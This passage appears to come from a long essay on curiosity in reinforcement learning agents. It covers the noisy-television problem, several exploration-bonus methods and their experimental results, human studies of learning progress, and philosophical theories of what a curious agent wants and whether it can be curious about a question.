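The noise is the randomness of the outcome, and the bias is the model's systematic error. The variance is the error that comes from training on a particular set of experiences, and it shrinks as experience accumulates. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it can only observe the total error, which may be large even when the variance is tiny. The literature also calls the noise, which is irreducible, *aleatoric* uncertainty, and the part that more experience would remove *epistemic* uncertainty. All the repairs below try to reward epistemic uncertainty without rewarding aleatoric uncertainty.

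### Televisions in mazes and games

Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their experiments on games, so they built a three-dimensional maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only that reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

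Pathak and colleagues' features should in principle leave out a television that changes by itself, just as they leave out leaves in a breeze. But if the agent has a remote control and can change the channel, a new picture is good evidence that it took that action. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record the picture, and the forward model then has to predict it.

Random network distillation can still reward noise, even though its target for a given image never changes. A television can keep showing images that the agent has never seen, and the predictor will be wrong about each new one. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors. They gave the agent an action whose only effect was to replace about half of its next observation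 with random values, and counted how many different states the agent visited. With the distillation bonus, the agent explored well without this noise and poorly with it. The researchers also modified *Mario* and *Space Invaders* so that an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. The distillation bonus and Pathak and colleagues' method both did better than pixel prediction in the ordinary games, but agents using either method got stuck on the photographs in the modified ones.

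In other tests, the distillation bonus proved vulnerable to some kinds of noise and not to others. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television through a randomly laid out maze and can watch it at any time. Watching it brought higher bonuses than anything else the researchers measured, and the agent did no better than one with no bonus. But in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), an agent with the distillation bonus still explored all of a small maze with added noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the method's vulnerability depends on how many new states the trap can supply.

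The trap also occurs in an unmodified game, *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car around a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves through the side of the screen and returns. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed from videos that an agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict either. In the earlier version of their paper, they report that this behaviour scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The agent's score rose as it covered less of the maze, so anyone judging its exploration by the score would have thought it was improving.

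### Rewarding the drop in error

The table suggests an obvious repair, which is to reward learning progress: the rate at which predictions improve. Schmidhuber's second controller of 1991 already aimed at something like it. In practice single errors jump about, so the program compares averages:

learning progress = average error in an earlier period − average error in the latest period

Oudeyer and Kaplan's *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, which used periods of 150 predictions, showed that this formula can register progress when a robot has learned nothing. A robot can bump into walls at random, where its predictions are poor, and then stop and look at the wall, where they are excellent. Its average error falls, and the formula counts the fall as progress. Likewise, if the error is 0.25 for rustling leaves and 0 for a white wall, turning from the leaves to the wall counts as 0.25 of progress.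 An agent that added up its gains and losses over a long period would lose that 0.25 on turning back, but Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot chose each action only for the immediate progress it predicted.

The program closes the loophole by comparing similar situations instead of consecutive ones. A robot looking at a wall should compare its error with the error it made the last time it looked at a wall. The program divides the robot's experience into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. When a region contains 250 examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as alike as possible. The robot usually picks the action from the region where its predictions have recently improved most, but one time in ten it picks at random so that it can discover other regions where its predictions improve.

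In their simulation, a two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sound. Low notes made the toy move randomly. High notes made it jump to the robot, so the distance between them was always about zero. Middle notes made it stand still, and the distance then depended on how the robot drove, which was harder to learn but possible. The robot first concentrated on the high notes, soon had nothing left to learn from them, and moved on to the middle ones. It spent as little time as it could on the low notes. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, describe a later experiment with a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat. The robot typically began with random movements of its body, then tried many actions on the objects around it, and later settled on the actions that suited each object, such as pushing or grasping. Nobody programmed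 this order, and in some runs the stages were reversed.

For this repair, the agent needs some way to decide which situations are similar, which is manageable for a robot with a few distance sensors and much harder for one that sees images. The agent also needs repeated visits to tell a real improvement from a lucky run, so a source of noise can distract it for a while. And the usual formula treats an increase in error as negative progress. If someone rewires a familiar lever, the error jumps, and the formula discourages the agent from pulling the lever just when there is something new to learn about it. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that a standard formula may be suboptimal and proposes using the size of the change regardless of its sign.

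### Information gain and disagreement

A more principled approach is to measure how much an observation changes what the agent's model implies about the world. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it on seeing new data. The bonus is the information gain, which measures how far the distribution has moved:

information gain = KL(distribution after the data ‖ distribution before)

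KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a lever always rings a bell and that it never does. One pull shows which is true and brings 1 bit of information. Tossing a coin already known to be fair brings none, because neither result changes the distribution. Tossing a coin of unknown bias does bring information, but each toss tends to bring less as the estimate settles. To choose an action, the agent averages the gain over the outcomes it might see, which gives the *expected* information gain.

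This solves the television problem exactly if the agent can compute it. But a model of images may be a neural network with millions of weights, and keeping an exact probability distribution over all of them is infeasible. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, note that the usual approximations take a lot of computation and are hard to scale up to Atari games or robotics. An approximation also loses the guarantee, because if it keeps registering changes in response to noise, the agent will keep watching.

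Training several forward models on the same experience is a cheaper way to estimate what the agent has yet to learn. The bonus is their disagreement:

bonus = variance of the models' predictions

If three models predict 0, 0.5 and 1 for a result they have never seen, the variance is about 0.17. After many tosses of the coin, all three predict 0.5 and the variance is zero, although each is still wrong on every toss. The method therefore separates ignorance from noise without a distribution over all possible models, but the designer has to train and run several networks instead of one. The models could also agree because they share a mistake, and the agent would then get no reward for seeking the data that would correct it.

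In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble bonus withstood the random values in MiniGrid but not the television in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*. In *Mario*, it did considerably worse when the television showed random pixels instead of photographs, presumably because there are so many different images that the models take too long to converge on the same average prediction.

### Subtracting the noise

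Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own repair estimates how random an outcome is and deducts this from the error. Their forward model has two outputs, one for the expected next observation and one for its variance:

bonus = squared error − *w* × predicted variance

The designer sets the weight *w*. Once the model has learned about the coin, it predicts a value of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so with *w* = 1 the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. During training, an error counts for less if the model predicted a high variance, but a second term penalises high predicted variance, so the model can't reduce its training loss by treating everything as noise.

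The correction needs only one network with an extra output. In MiniGrid, the random values hardly affected the corrected agent, and in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* the method far outperformed ordinary pixel prediction when there was a noisy television. Adding the correction to Pathak and colleagues' method also let the agent escape the trap in *Bank Heist*. When the correction was added to pixel prediction, the agent found that the police left it alone if it robbed no banks. It then explored the maze well in four of five runs, but gave up exploring in the fifth.

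The results depend on a setting that determines how readily the model predicts noise. In one MiniGrid comparison, with this setting at 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With the setting at 1, it found 85 without the television and only 5 with it. *Mario* was less sensitive to the setting, but a bad choice still left the agent distracted by the television. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not remove exactly the random part of the error, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable for data unlike anything in training. That is a problem for exploration, because the agent most needs an accurate bonus in unfamiliar territory. A difficult but learnable pattern could also look like noise at first, and the bonus for studying it would then disappear too early.

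### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues return to learning progress and try to make it work with images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, dispenses with regions and uses a second network to estimate how large the error used to be. The program updates its forward model at regular intervals. Between updates it records the logarithm of the model's error for each observation and action. It then trains an *error model* on these records to predict how wrong the forward model was, in a case like this one, before its latest update. The bonus is the difference:

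bonus = predicted log error before the update − actual log error now

If the update cuts the lever's error from 0.5 to 0.25, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The coin's error doesn't change, so its bonus is zero. The logarithm makes the bonus depend only on proportional improvement, so a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 also earns 0.69. If the lever's error kept halving at every visit, as in the table, the bonus would stay the same forever. Real models eventually stop improving, and the bonus then vanishes.

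Hou and colleagues argue that averaging over past errors avoids a problem with the seemingly simpler method of keeping a copy of the old forward model and running both models on the new observation. They say a comparison with one particular earlier model can come out negative even when the data was informative. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, including normally distributed noise of constant size, the bonus is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is stronger than what they prove. The lower bound rules out a large gain with a tiny bonus, but it allows a large bonus with very little gain.

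Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by an identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the bonuses for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and until then its bonuses for the two kinds differed enough to draw an agent towards the random pairs for a time. A third method, which rewards observations for being unlike those in memory, gave larger bonuses for the random pairs throughout the test.

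Hou and colleagues then used a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states and ran each method ten times with no reward except its bonus. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the method based on memory came first with 1,276, and the reported averages imply about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring. Over all three versions, Learning Progress Monitoring averaged 1,348 states, which was 7.6 percent more than the next best method but less than two-thirds of the maze.

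They also tested the methods on Atari games, adding idle actions that could bring up random photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. The photographs lowered its score by 3.9 percent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 percent in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3 percent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method with the best score in the ordinary *Space Invaders* lost all of its score when the photographs were added. Learning Progress Monitoring resisted noise well, but these results are weaker evidence about hard exploration, since *Space Invaders*, unlike *Montezuma's Revenge*, gives points for every alien the player shoots. It needs about as much computation as Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method and much less than an ensemble.

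### Learning progress in people

Hou and colleagues took the idea from research on human curiosity. Psychologists have long suspected that people prefer things neither completely familiar nor completely new. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes cite an experiment by Kidd and colleagues (2012) in which infants preferred to look at stimuli of intermediate complexity. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, a recent paper on machine curiosity, describes human curiosity as greatest at intermediate levels of novelty or uncertainty.

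Learning progress would explain the preference for intermediate complexity without assuming that the preference is built in. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of an infant looking at a wall, at her own moving hand, and at cars going past the window. The wall is too easy to predict, and she has no way of learning the colour of the next car. Her hand's movements are difficult to predict at first but learnable, so that is where her predictions improve. A preference for intermediate complexity could therefore be a side effect of a preference for progress. But the two preferences should lead to different behaviour with a coin that lands heads four times out of five. The coin is moderately unpredictable, but once someone knows the odds, there is nothing more to learn from it. Someone drawn to learning progress should then lose interest, while someone drawn to moderate unpredictability should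 keep watching. Observing a general preference for intermediate complexity is therefore not enough to establish which of the two is responsible.

Experiments with free choice come closer to an answer. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let people choose between learning activities and compared possible guides to their choices, including the percentage of answers they got right and their learning progress. These two measures can conflict, since an easy activity brings many right answers but little progress. Ten and colleagues present their results as evidence that people use such measures, which take little computation and can keep people from wasting effort on activities they can't learn, while still letting them take on hard ones they can.

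In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making more learning progress. When they left, their next choice depended on both how much progress they expected there and how new the environment looked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 102 children playing a touchscreen game. The children guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters at any time. They tended to choose characters newer to them and that offered more progress, and children with more interest in making progress also learned better.

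Learning progress therefore seems to be part of human curiosity, but novelty contributes separately in both of these studies. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* discusses learning progress alongside an older, competing view that curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know.

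## What the noisy television shows about what a curious agent wants

An agent that stays in front of a noisy television for the rest of its run has failed to do what its designer intended, but it is harder to say whether it has failed to get what it wanted. The content of a desire is whatever would satisfy it, and we often infer that content from what a creature stays with and what it leaves. Static is a good test because it offers some of the things a curious agent might want without the others, while an ordinary maze offers them all at once.

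### Four candidates

Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, notes that psychologists sometimes describe curiosity as a desire for knowledge and sometimes as a desire for information, and rarely explain how the two are related. The bonuses suggest two other things a curious agent might want, new observations and surprise. "Information" here has its engineering sense, in which less probable observations carry more information. For now, "surprise" means prediction error. Gaining knowledge means learning something true.

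Schmidhuber compared a screen of white noise with a room that is always dark. Two more cases help to separate the candidates: a lamp that flashes red and green in a long repeating order, and a mirror at the end of a corridor that makes the corridor look twice as long.

| What the agent wants | White noise | Dark room | Lamp with a pattern | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New observations | Stays | Leaves | Leaves after seeing both colours | Satisfied by the new view |
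| Information | Stays | Leaves | Leaves once it can predict the order | Satisfied by the unlikely view |
| Surprise | Stays | Leaves | Leaves once it can predict the order | Satisfied by the unexpected view |
| Knowledge gain | Leaves on finding nothing to learn | Leaves | Leaves once it knows the order | Not satisfied, but may not notice |

The mirror is hard to use as a test. An agent that wants surprise has what it wanted as soon as it sees the long corridor, while an agent that wants knowledge has only a false map. But the second agent can't tell this yet, so it may behave the same way as the first. The difference would show if the agents could check easily, say by touching the glass, because the one that wants knowledge would have a reason to check even if it expected a bigger surprise from another mirror nearby.

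White noise distinguishes a desire for knowledge from the other three candidates only if the desire is for knowledge that still applies a moment later, such as knowledge of a regularity. An agent watching static always knows what the screen currently looks like, so static would satisfy a desire for any knowledge at all.

In the maze experiments, the television kept agents with a prediction-error bonus from reaching the goal, at least for a long time. This is evidence against a desire for knowledge, but it isn't decisive, because people can want something and still look for it in the wrong place, as a prospector does when he pans a river that has no gold.

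### Mistaken or satisfied?

If such an agent does want something, and has not merely learned a habit of pressing the channel button, it may be mistaken in the way the prospector is. On this reading, the function of its bonus is to track what can be learned, and noise triggers the bonus wrongly. Alternatively, the agent may want unpredictable pictures, in which case it is getting what it wants, though not doing what its designer hoped.

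To choose between these readings, we need an account of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Many philosophers appeal to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that they usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. A state can then be wrong in roughly the way a heart can malfunction.

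For Fred Dretske, the relevant history is one of learning. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system already correlates with red pellets. Pecking while in that state brings tasty food, so learning connects the state to pecking. Because the correlation helped establish this connection, the state acquires the function of indicating red pellets.

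The corresponding state in the maze agent is the internal state it has when the television fills its view. If the agent saw the television during training, learning connected that state to staying put because the state occurred alongside large prediction errors. The agent gained no lasting knowledge in that state, since there is none to gain from static. On Dretske's theory, the state therefore correctly indicates large errors.

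It is harder to say what an agent trained without a television wants, because unfamiliar rooms gave it both large prediction errors and things to learn. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2021) describes the same difficulty for a bird that eats flies. The state that controls the bird's feeding correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and reinforcement is sensitive only to how well each of these correlates with the reward. If an agent wants whatever correlates best with its reward, prediction error is a better candidate than learnable facts, because the program computes the reward from prediction error, and learnable facts don't always come with reward.

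Ruth Millikan's theory gives more support to the idea that the agent is mistaken. She separates the producer of a signal from its consumer, and holds that the consumer's response determines what the signal represents. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at the leopard alarm, look up at the eagle alarm and look down at the snake alarm. Each call is true in the circumstances where the response to it would help the monkey survive. In a curious agent, the producer is the module that computes the bonus and the consumer is the learning algorithm, which responds by making the latest actions more likely. If engineers keep such bonuses because they lead agents to places where there is something to learn, the response is appropriate only in those places, and a bonus for static falsely signals that there is something to learn.

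But engineers keep these bonuses for different reasons, such as to get a better world model or a higher score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Two identical programs in front of identical televisions would then be making different mistakes because their engineers had different aims. Anyone who thinks that content depends on history may accept this. A more serious problem is that a false alarm in the bonus doesn't show that the trained agent's *desire* has gone wrong. Our liking for sweetness presumably evolved because sweet things contained energy. An artificial sweetener therefore causes a false alarm in this sense, but someone who drinks diet cola for the taste still gets what they wanted.

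Butlin's view allows for this difference between a part and the whole. If training preserves a feature of a system because of an effect it has, the feature's function is to produce that effect. A whole system has a goal only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and rewards, which is true of reinforcement learning but not of training an image classifier. Such a system's goal is to get more reward over the whole episode. When the reward is prediction error, watching the television serves that goal very well.

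Butlin's account still allows an agent to fail. Suppose engineers switch off an agent's learning and then unplug the television, and the agent goes on standing in front of the blank screen. Butlin still counts it as an agent because its history explains what it does, and by the standard set by that history, it is now wasting its time. However, Butlin does not intend the account to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The account gives us a standard of success for the agent, which is less than a desire.

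On Buckner's theory, a representation's content depends on the future rather than the past. The content is whatever error-correction learning would tend to make the representation indicate better, if learning revised it at all. A creature that takes a plastic decoy for a duck will predict quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake and can change what it counts as a duck. So its representation can be about ducks even while decoys still fool it. If a frog would keep snapping at pellets however often they turned out not to be flies, there is no such reason to think it represents flies.

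An agent with a plain prediction-error bonus is like the frog. Its forward model registers an error at every new picture, but that error is the agent's reward. Nothing in the system registers that the agent stayed to learn something and learned nothing. An agent rewarded for learning progress, by contrast, loses its reward when its predictions fail to improve, and its policy then changes. There is some case for saying that this agent took the static to be learnable and found out that it wasn't. If so, the repairs to the bonus change what the agent could want as well as where it goes. Buckner developed the theory for representations of things like ducks, so applying it to desires is an extension. Applied this way, it supports the same conclusion as Dretske and Butlin, that the agent with the plain bonus is satisfied.

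### Surprise as a proxy for knowledge

Nagel, by contrast, argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge even in a rat or an octopus, which may have no concept of knowledge.

She begins with behaviour that bodily needs don't explain. Octopuses touch food more when they are hungry, but they explore plastic toys just as much when they are full. She then takes knowledge to be a state that can exist only if its content is true, so nobody can know that a door is locked when it is open. Trial and error can produce such states even in a simple learner. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, might win an early game with a bad move and give that move a high value. That value will not last through millions of varied games, and those that do usually last because the move is good.

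Creatures like us learn largely by correcting errors in our predictions, so we tend to gain knowledge when events violate our expectations. An animal can feel surprise without having a concept of knowledge. If surprise works as a reward, the animal will seek out surprising situations and generally learn from them. This is useful where food is scarce and takes a long series of actions to obtain, because the animal will already know much about its surroundings when it needs to eat.

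Surprise is therefore a proxy for knowledge gain, which is the aim. Nagel compares this to thirst, in which neurons in the forebrain measure changes in ion concentration. The function of thirst is to maintain the fluid balance of the whole body, and producing a certain ion concentration in the forebrain is only a means to this. A proxy can stop tracking its aim, as happens in diseases that disrupt thirst. Similarly, an illusion can surprise an animal but leave it with a false belief instead of knowledge.

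The comparison supports a claim about what curiosity is for more than it supports a claim about what a curious animal wants. A thirsty animal wants to drink. It doesn't seem to want an ion concentration, which is the proxy, or a fluid balance, which is the aim. The object of curiosity might also differ from its proxy and its aim, and be something like what is inside the box. Natural selection makes knowledge the aim of curiosity in animals, whereas only the engineer's purposes can give a machine's bonus an aim.

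### Is static surprising?

Nagel holds that static is rich in information but unsurprising, because we have no particular expectations about the next picture. If she is right, an animal that seeks surprise will ignore static, and getting stuck on it is a fault of certain machines.

Suppose the screen shows one of 256 equally likely pictures. Each picture's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, is then:

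surprisal = −log₂(1/256) = 8 bits

A viewer who knows the odds expects 8 bits and receives 8, so the excess is zero. In this sense the picture is no more surprising than expected, and Nagel is right. But a prediction-error bonus does not depend on the excess, so the agent still receives one for nearly every picture, as it did for every coin toss.

The excess doesn't fit Nagel's argument very well either. She accepts that artificial agents can get stuck on coin flips or on a channel that changes at random when they act, and she calls these events "mildly surprising". But a fair coin flip carries 1 bit, which is the amount expected, so its excess is zero too.

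Now suppose that the screen shows the same picture every time, but the viewer doesn't know this and gives all 256 pictures equal odds. The first picture again carries 8 bits where the viewer expected 8. Once the viewer starts to favour that picture, its surprisal is below what they expect, so the excess is negative. The viewer learns throughout without any positive excess. The plain error corrects their predictions, and at first it is the same for the fixed picture as for static. Nagel needs a kind of surprise that is absent from static and present when we learn, and neither the excess nor the plain error meets both requirements. She could reply that the proxy is improvement in prediction, which she mentions as another way of building artificial curiosity. That would give her a better proxy and keep the structure of her argument.

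### Shock pens, coins and gamblers

In an experiment by Hsee and Ruan, in *The Pandora Effect* (2016), people who thought they were waiting for another study sat in a room with a box of pens, which an assistant said they could click to pass the time. Ten pens with red stickers would give a mildly painful electric shock, ten with green stickers would not, and of the ten with yellow stickers, some would and some would not. Nagel reports that in four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. Individuals differed a great deal, with a standard deviation of 3.67 for yellow pens.

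Someone who wanted variety could have alternated between red and green. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have a desire to resolve uncertainty, whatever the consequences. This desire doesn't seem to be for pleasure. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that, in this research, people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who faced certain outcomes.

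If a yellow pen is as likely to give an electric shock as not, clicking it provides 1 bit of information. Tossing a coin provides the same amount, yet few people spend long tossing coins. Nagel's explanation is that a coin toss has a familiar result and no consequences, while clicking a pen may bring a new sensation and also shows what kind of object the pen is. That creates expectations that may later prove wrong, and reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to more surprise in the long run over a small surprise now.

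The distinction between a lasting fact and a passing result is a good one. But the appeal to the long run does not work for plain prediction error, because a pen whose behaviour one can learn, like the lever, eventually yields less prediction error than a coin. The explanation works better if people want knowledge that lasts. One could test this with pens that each have a 50% chance of giving a shock on every click. People who want lasting knowledge should lose interest in such pens once they understand them, while people who want to resolve uncertainty should keep clicking.

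Some evidence suggests that curious agents want plain information. Nagel cites experiments in which rhesus monkeys gave up juice to learn the outcomes of gambles early, although they couldn't use the knowledge, and gave up most when the odds were close to even. People also report more curiosity about gambles with less certain outcomes. But a gamble has a prize, so the monkeys and the people may have cared about the result in a way that nobody cares about an idle coin toss.

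The same problem affects what we can learn from gamblers, who spend hours with devices whose results they can't learn to predict. Money is an obvious reason, and excitement may be another. Nagel concedes that people sometimes get stuck changing channels or playing pointless games, so human curiosity can fail this way too. Two gamblers at the same roulette wheel may also want different things. One believes the wheel has a pattern and is trying to find it, while the other knows the odds and enjoys the suspense. If we convinced both of them that the wheel was fair, only the first would have a reason to leave. An agent with a plain prediction-error bonus resembles the second gambler.

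## Can an agent with a reward bonus be curious about a question?

The gambler who looks for a pattern in the roulette wheel is curious about a particular question, whether the wheel is biased. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) call this specific curiosity. It is what people mean when they say they are curious to know who committed the murder in a novel, and it differs from looking around for something to relieve boredom. The formula for a surprise or novelty bonus doesn't refer to any particular fact, so an agent might seek surprise, or even knowledge, without ever being curious about a question.

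### A desire to know

Philosophers have traditionally held that a curious person wants to know something. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a manuscript critical of existing accounts, lists Timothy Williamson and Alvin Goldman among those who hold a version of this view. The psychologist George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory also fits it, because it defines the gap partly by what people wish to know. These accounts are metacognitive, meaning that they treat curiosity as partly a thought about one's own mind. They match the way people talk, and they explain why finding out ends curiosity.

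A desire to know seems to require a concept of knowledge. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that a creature can't want food unless it can identify some foodstuffs, and that wanting knowledge likewise takes some grasp of what knowledge is. Researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can represent states of mind. Yet young rats run up and down the corridors of a new maze and sniff in its corners, and pigeons will give something up to learn whether food is coming, even when they can't affect whether it comes. If Carruthers is right, either these animals are not curious or they have a concept for which we lack independent evidence.

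Like Nagel, the manuscript holds that the function of curiosity is to produce knowledge, but it denies that a curious animal must represent knowledge as its goal. Similarly, a hungry animal may just have an urge to eat the thing in front of it.

### An attitude towards a question

Since 2010, Dennis Whitcomb, Jane Friedman and Carruthers have each proposed that curiosity is an attitude whose content is a question. A question picks out a set of possible answers. A monkey that wonders which of two hiding places contains food has a desire-like state directed at those two alternatives, and this state moves it to find out which is right. The monkey has to think about food and places, but not about its own mind.

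An agent also doesn't have to think of the right answer in advance to be curious about a question. Ady and colleagues borrow the philosopher İlhan İnan's term *inostensible concept* for an idea of something one does not know, assembled from ideas one already has. In their example, a reader of a detective story learns of a splash of dark fluid on a white wall. The reader knows what fluids and walls are, so they can wonder how the fluid got there and recognise the answer on the next page, which is that two clergymen threw soup. İnan thinks that this kind of curiosity needs language, which would exclude infants and animals. Ady and colleagues consider that conclusion hasty.

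*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects that curiosity fades by degrees, whereas a question is either answered or not. Suppose a young rat in a maze is curious about the question "What is near here?" Finding one corner answers it, yet the rat keeps exploring, a little less eagerly as the place becomes familiar. A defender can reply that people usually mean more by a question than its words. If someone asks a friend what is nearby because it is time for lunch, a church doesn't count as an answer, and a full answer would mention several restaurants. Similarly, the rat's question might be what the main landmarks are, in enough detail to find its way around, and that can be answered more or less fully. The paper accepts that such graded questions would work, but considers it unlikely that rats, let alone bees, represent anything so complicated.

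An animal can be more or less sure of the answer to a simple question, so the defender doesn't need such complicated ones. If food is equally likely to be in any of four corridors, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If a scent then makes one corridor 70% likely and leaves the others at 10% each, the uncertainty falls to about 1.36 bits. The question still has four possible answers, but the animal has less left to find out, and its curiosity could fade along with the uncertainty. A rat exploring a whole maze could also have many small questions, one for each turning, and settle them one at a time.

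The manuscript also raises the problem of how a question could compete with other motives. Someone watching a grizzly bear may be curious about what it will do and also afraid of it. Fear makes the bear's approach seem bad, but a question is neither good nor bad, so it is unclear what would be weighed against the fear. If it is the expected reward of *learning* the answer, the questioning account seems to need a concept of learning after all. This objection is weaker than it looks, because staying to watch could seem attractive simply because watching has been rewarding before, just as a reinforcement learning program can give an action a high value without representing why the action leads to reward.

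### Signals of ignorance

Carruthers argued in 2018 that ignorance can cause a state in an animal without the animal representing its ignorance. He was replying to the objection that the obvious trigger for a questioning attitude is noticing that one doesn't know the answer, which would again involve thoughts about one's own mind. He drew on models of recognition in which groups of neurons stand for different alternatives. Each group becomes more active as evidence for its alternative comes in, and inhibits the others until one group reaches a threshold.

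For example, suppose a chimpanzee hears the dominant male of her troop threaten an adolescent. The neurons that represent a win by the dominant male quickly reach the threshold, and she pays no further attention. But if she hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one, the neurons for neither outcome reach the threshold, and this makes her curious about who will win.

If curiosity began only after every alternative had failed, it would have to wait for some time limit, but it often begins almost at once. Carruthers later proposed that a separate group of neurons signals ignorance and competes with the others from the start. He compares this to deciding whether a string of letters is a word, which researchers have modelled with a separate signal that grows when recognition fails. Nagel reports that Carruthers also came to accept a signal that learning is happening, because an animal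 can improve its ways of investigating only if success is rewarding. An animal can have both signals, which carry information about its ignorance and learning, without having a model of its own mind.

### Curiosity without a question

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* also explains curiosity with a signal of ignorance, but without a question. On this theory, the signal directly produces urges to attend, approach, sniff or handle, depending on the species and the situation. The brain predicts the results of these movements and marks them as attractive, so an animal can weigh investigating a bear against running away. Learning then reduces the signal, which is rewarding and reinforces whatever the animal did. Every step can come in degrees. For example, as a rat gets to know a maze, the signal weakens and so does the urge to explore.

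The theory has more to explain in people than in insects. The manuscript suggests that children learn to ask questions the same way they learn other rewarded actions. For example, a parent reading a story asks what the little bear will do, then turns the page, and the child learns that such questions lead to finding something out. Ordinary learning is then supposed to extend curiosity as far as the causes of global warming.

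A remaining problem is that people can make the same movement to answer different questions. Suppose two people go to a window, one to see whether it is raining and the other to see whether the post has come. If the blind is stuck, the first will look up the weather and the second will go down to the letterbox. The manuscript treats talk of an implicit question in such behaviour as just a way of redescribing the urges and rewards. But something has to explain why each person treats that particular action as a substitute for looking out of the window, and a represented set of answers would explain it.

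### The rats' bedding and the sealed envelope

Carruthers holds that curiosity always, or almost always, starts with a prediction error. Nagel doubts that this covers animals that seek out surprises. In an experiment reported in 1925, rats that had gone 24 hours without food returned to cages where food was openly available. If someone had changed the bedding while they were away, they explored it before eating. Nothing hidden in the bedding had surprised them yet. Carruthers could answer that fresh bedding smells different, which already causes a prediction error. This answer works less well for rats that cross an electrified floor to explore a new area, because nothing there has had much chance to surprise them.

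Nagel's other example is a sealed envelope that someone has promised not to open. After three days on the hall table, the envelope looks the same, but the person has grown more curious about its contents. No new prediction error explains this. A continuing signal of ignorance could explain why the curiosity lasts, but not why it grows, since the person knows as much about the contents as before.

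But the curiosity may not be one continuous state. Ady and colleagues hold that specific curiosity ends when something distracts us, so the three days may contain many episodes, each starting when the person passes the table. They cite experiments by Golman and colleagues in which people who had failed to solve a puzzle could do a small chore to get the solution. People were more likely to accept this offer if they received it immediately than if they received it 24 hours later. But those who waited presumably weren't reminded of the puzzle several times a day, as the person who passes the table is.

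Nagel also questions Carruthers's account of what satisfies curiosity, which Carruthers sometimes describes as knowledge and sometimes as belief. If any belief that answers the question is enough, a false answer satisfies curiosity as well as a true one, and it is less clear what an animal gains from being curious. Carruthers could reply, as Nagel acknowledges, that examining things closely generally makes our judgements more accurate.

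Nagel suggests that an agent can be drawn to an action because it expects not to know what will happen. This would help explain why an agent would open the envelope, which hasn't surprised it so far but probably would if opened. She mentions a program that can predict when its own predictions will fail.

### Three agents and a closed box

To be curious about a question, a machine would need something that represents the possible answers and directs its actions towards finding out which is right. The pursuit would have to stop once the machine had found out. Suppose a closed box contains either a ball or a bell, and the contents never change. One look inside is enough to find out which it is.

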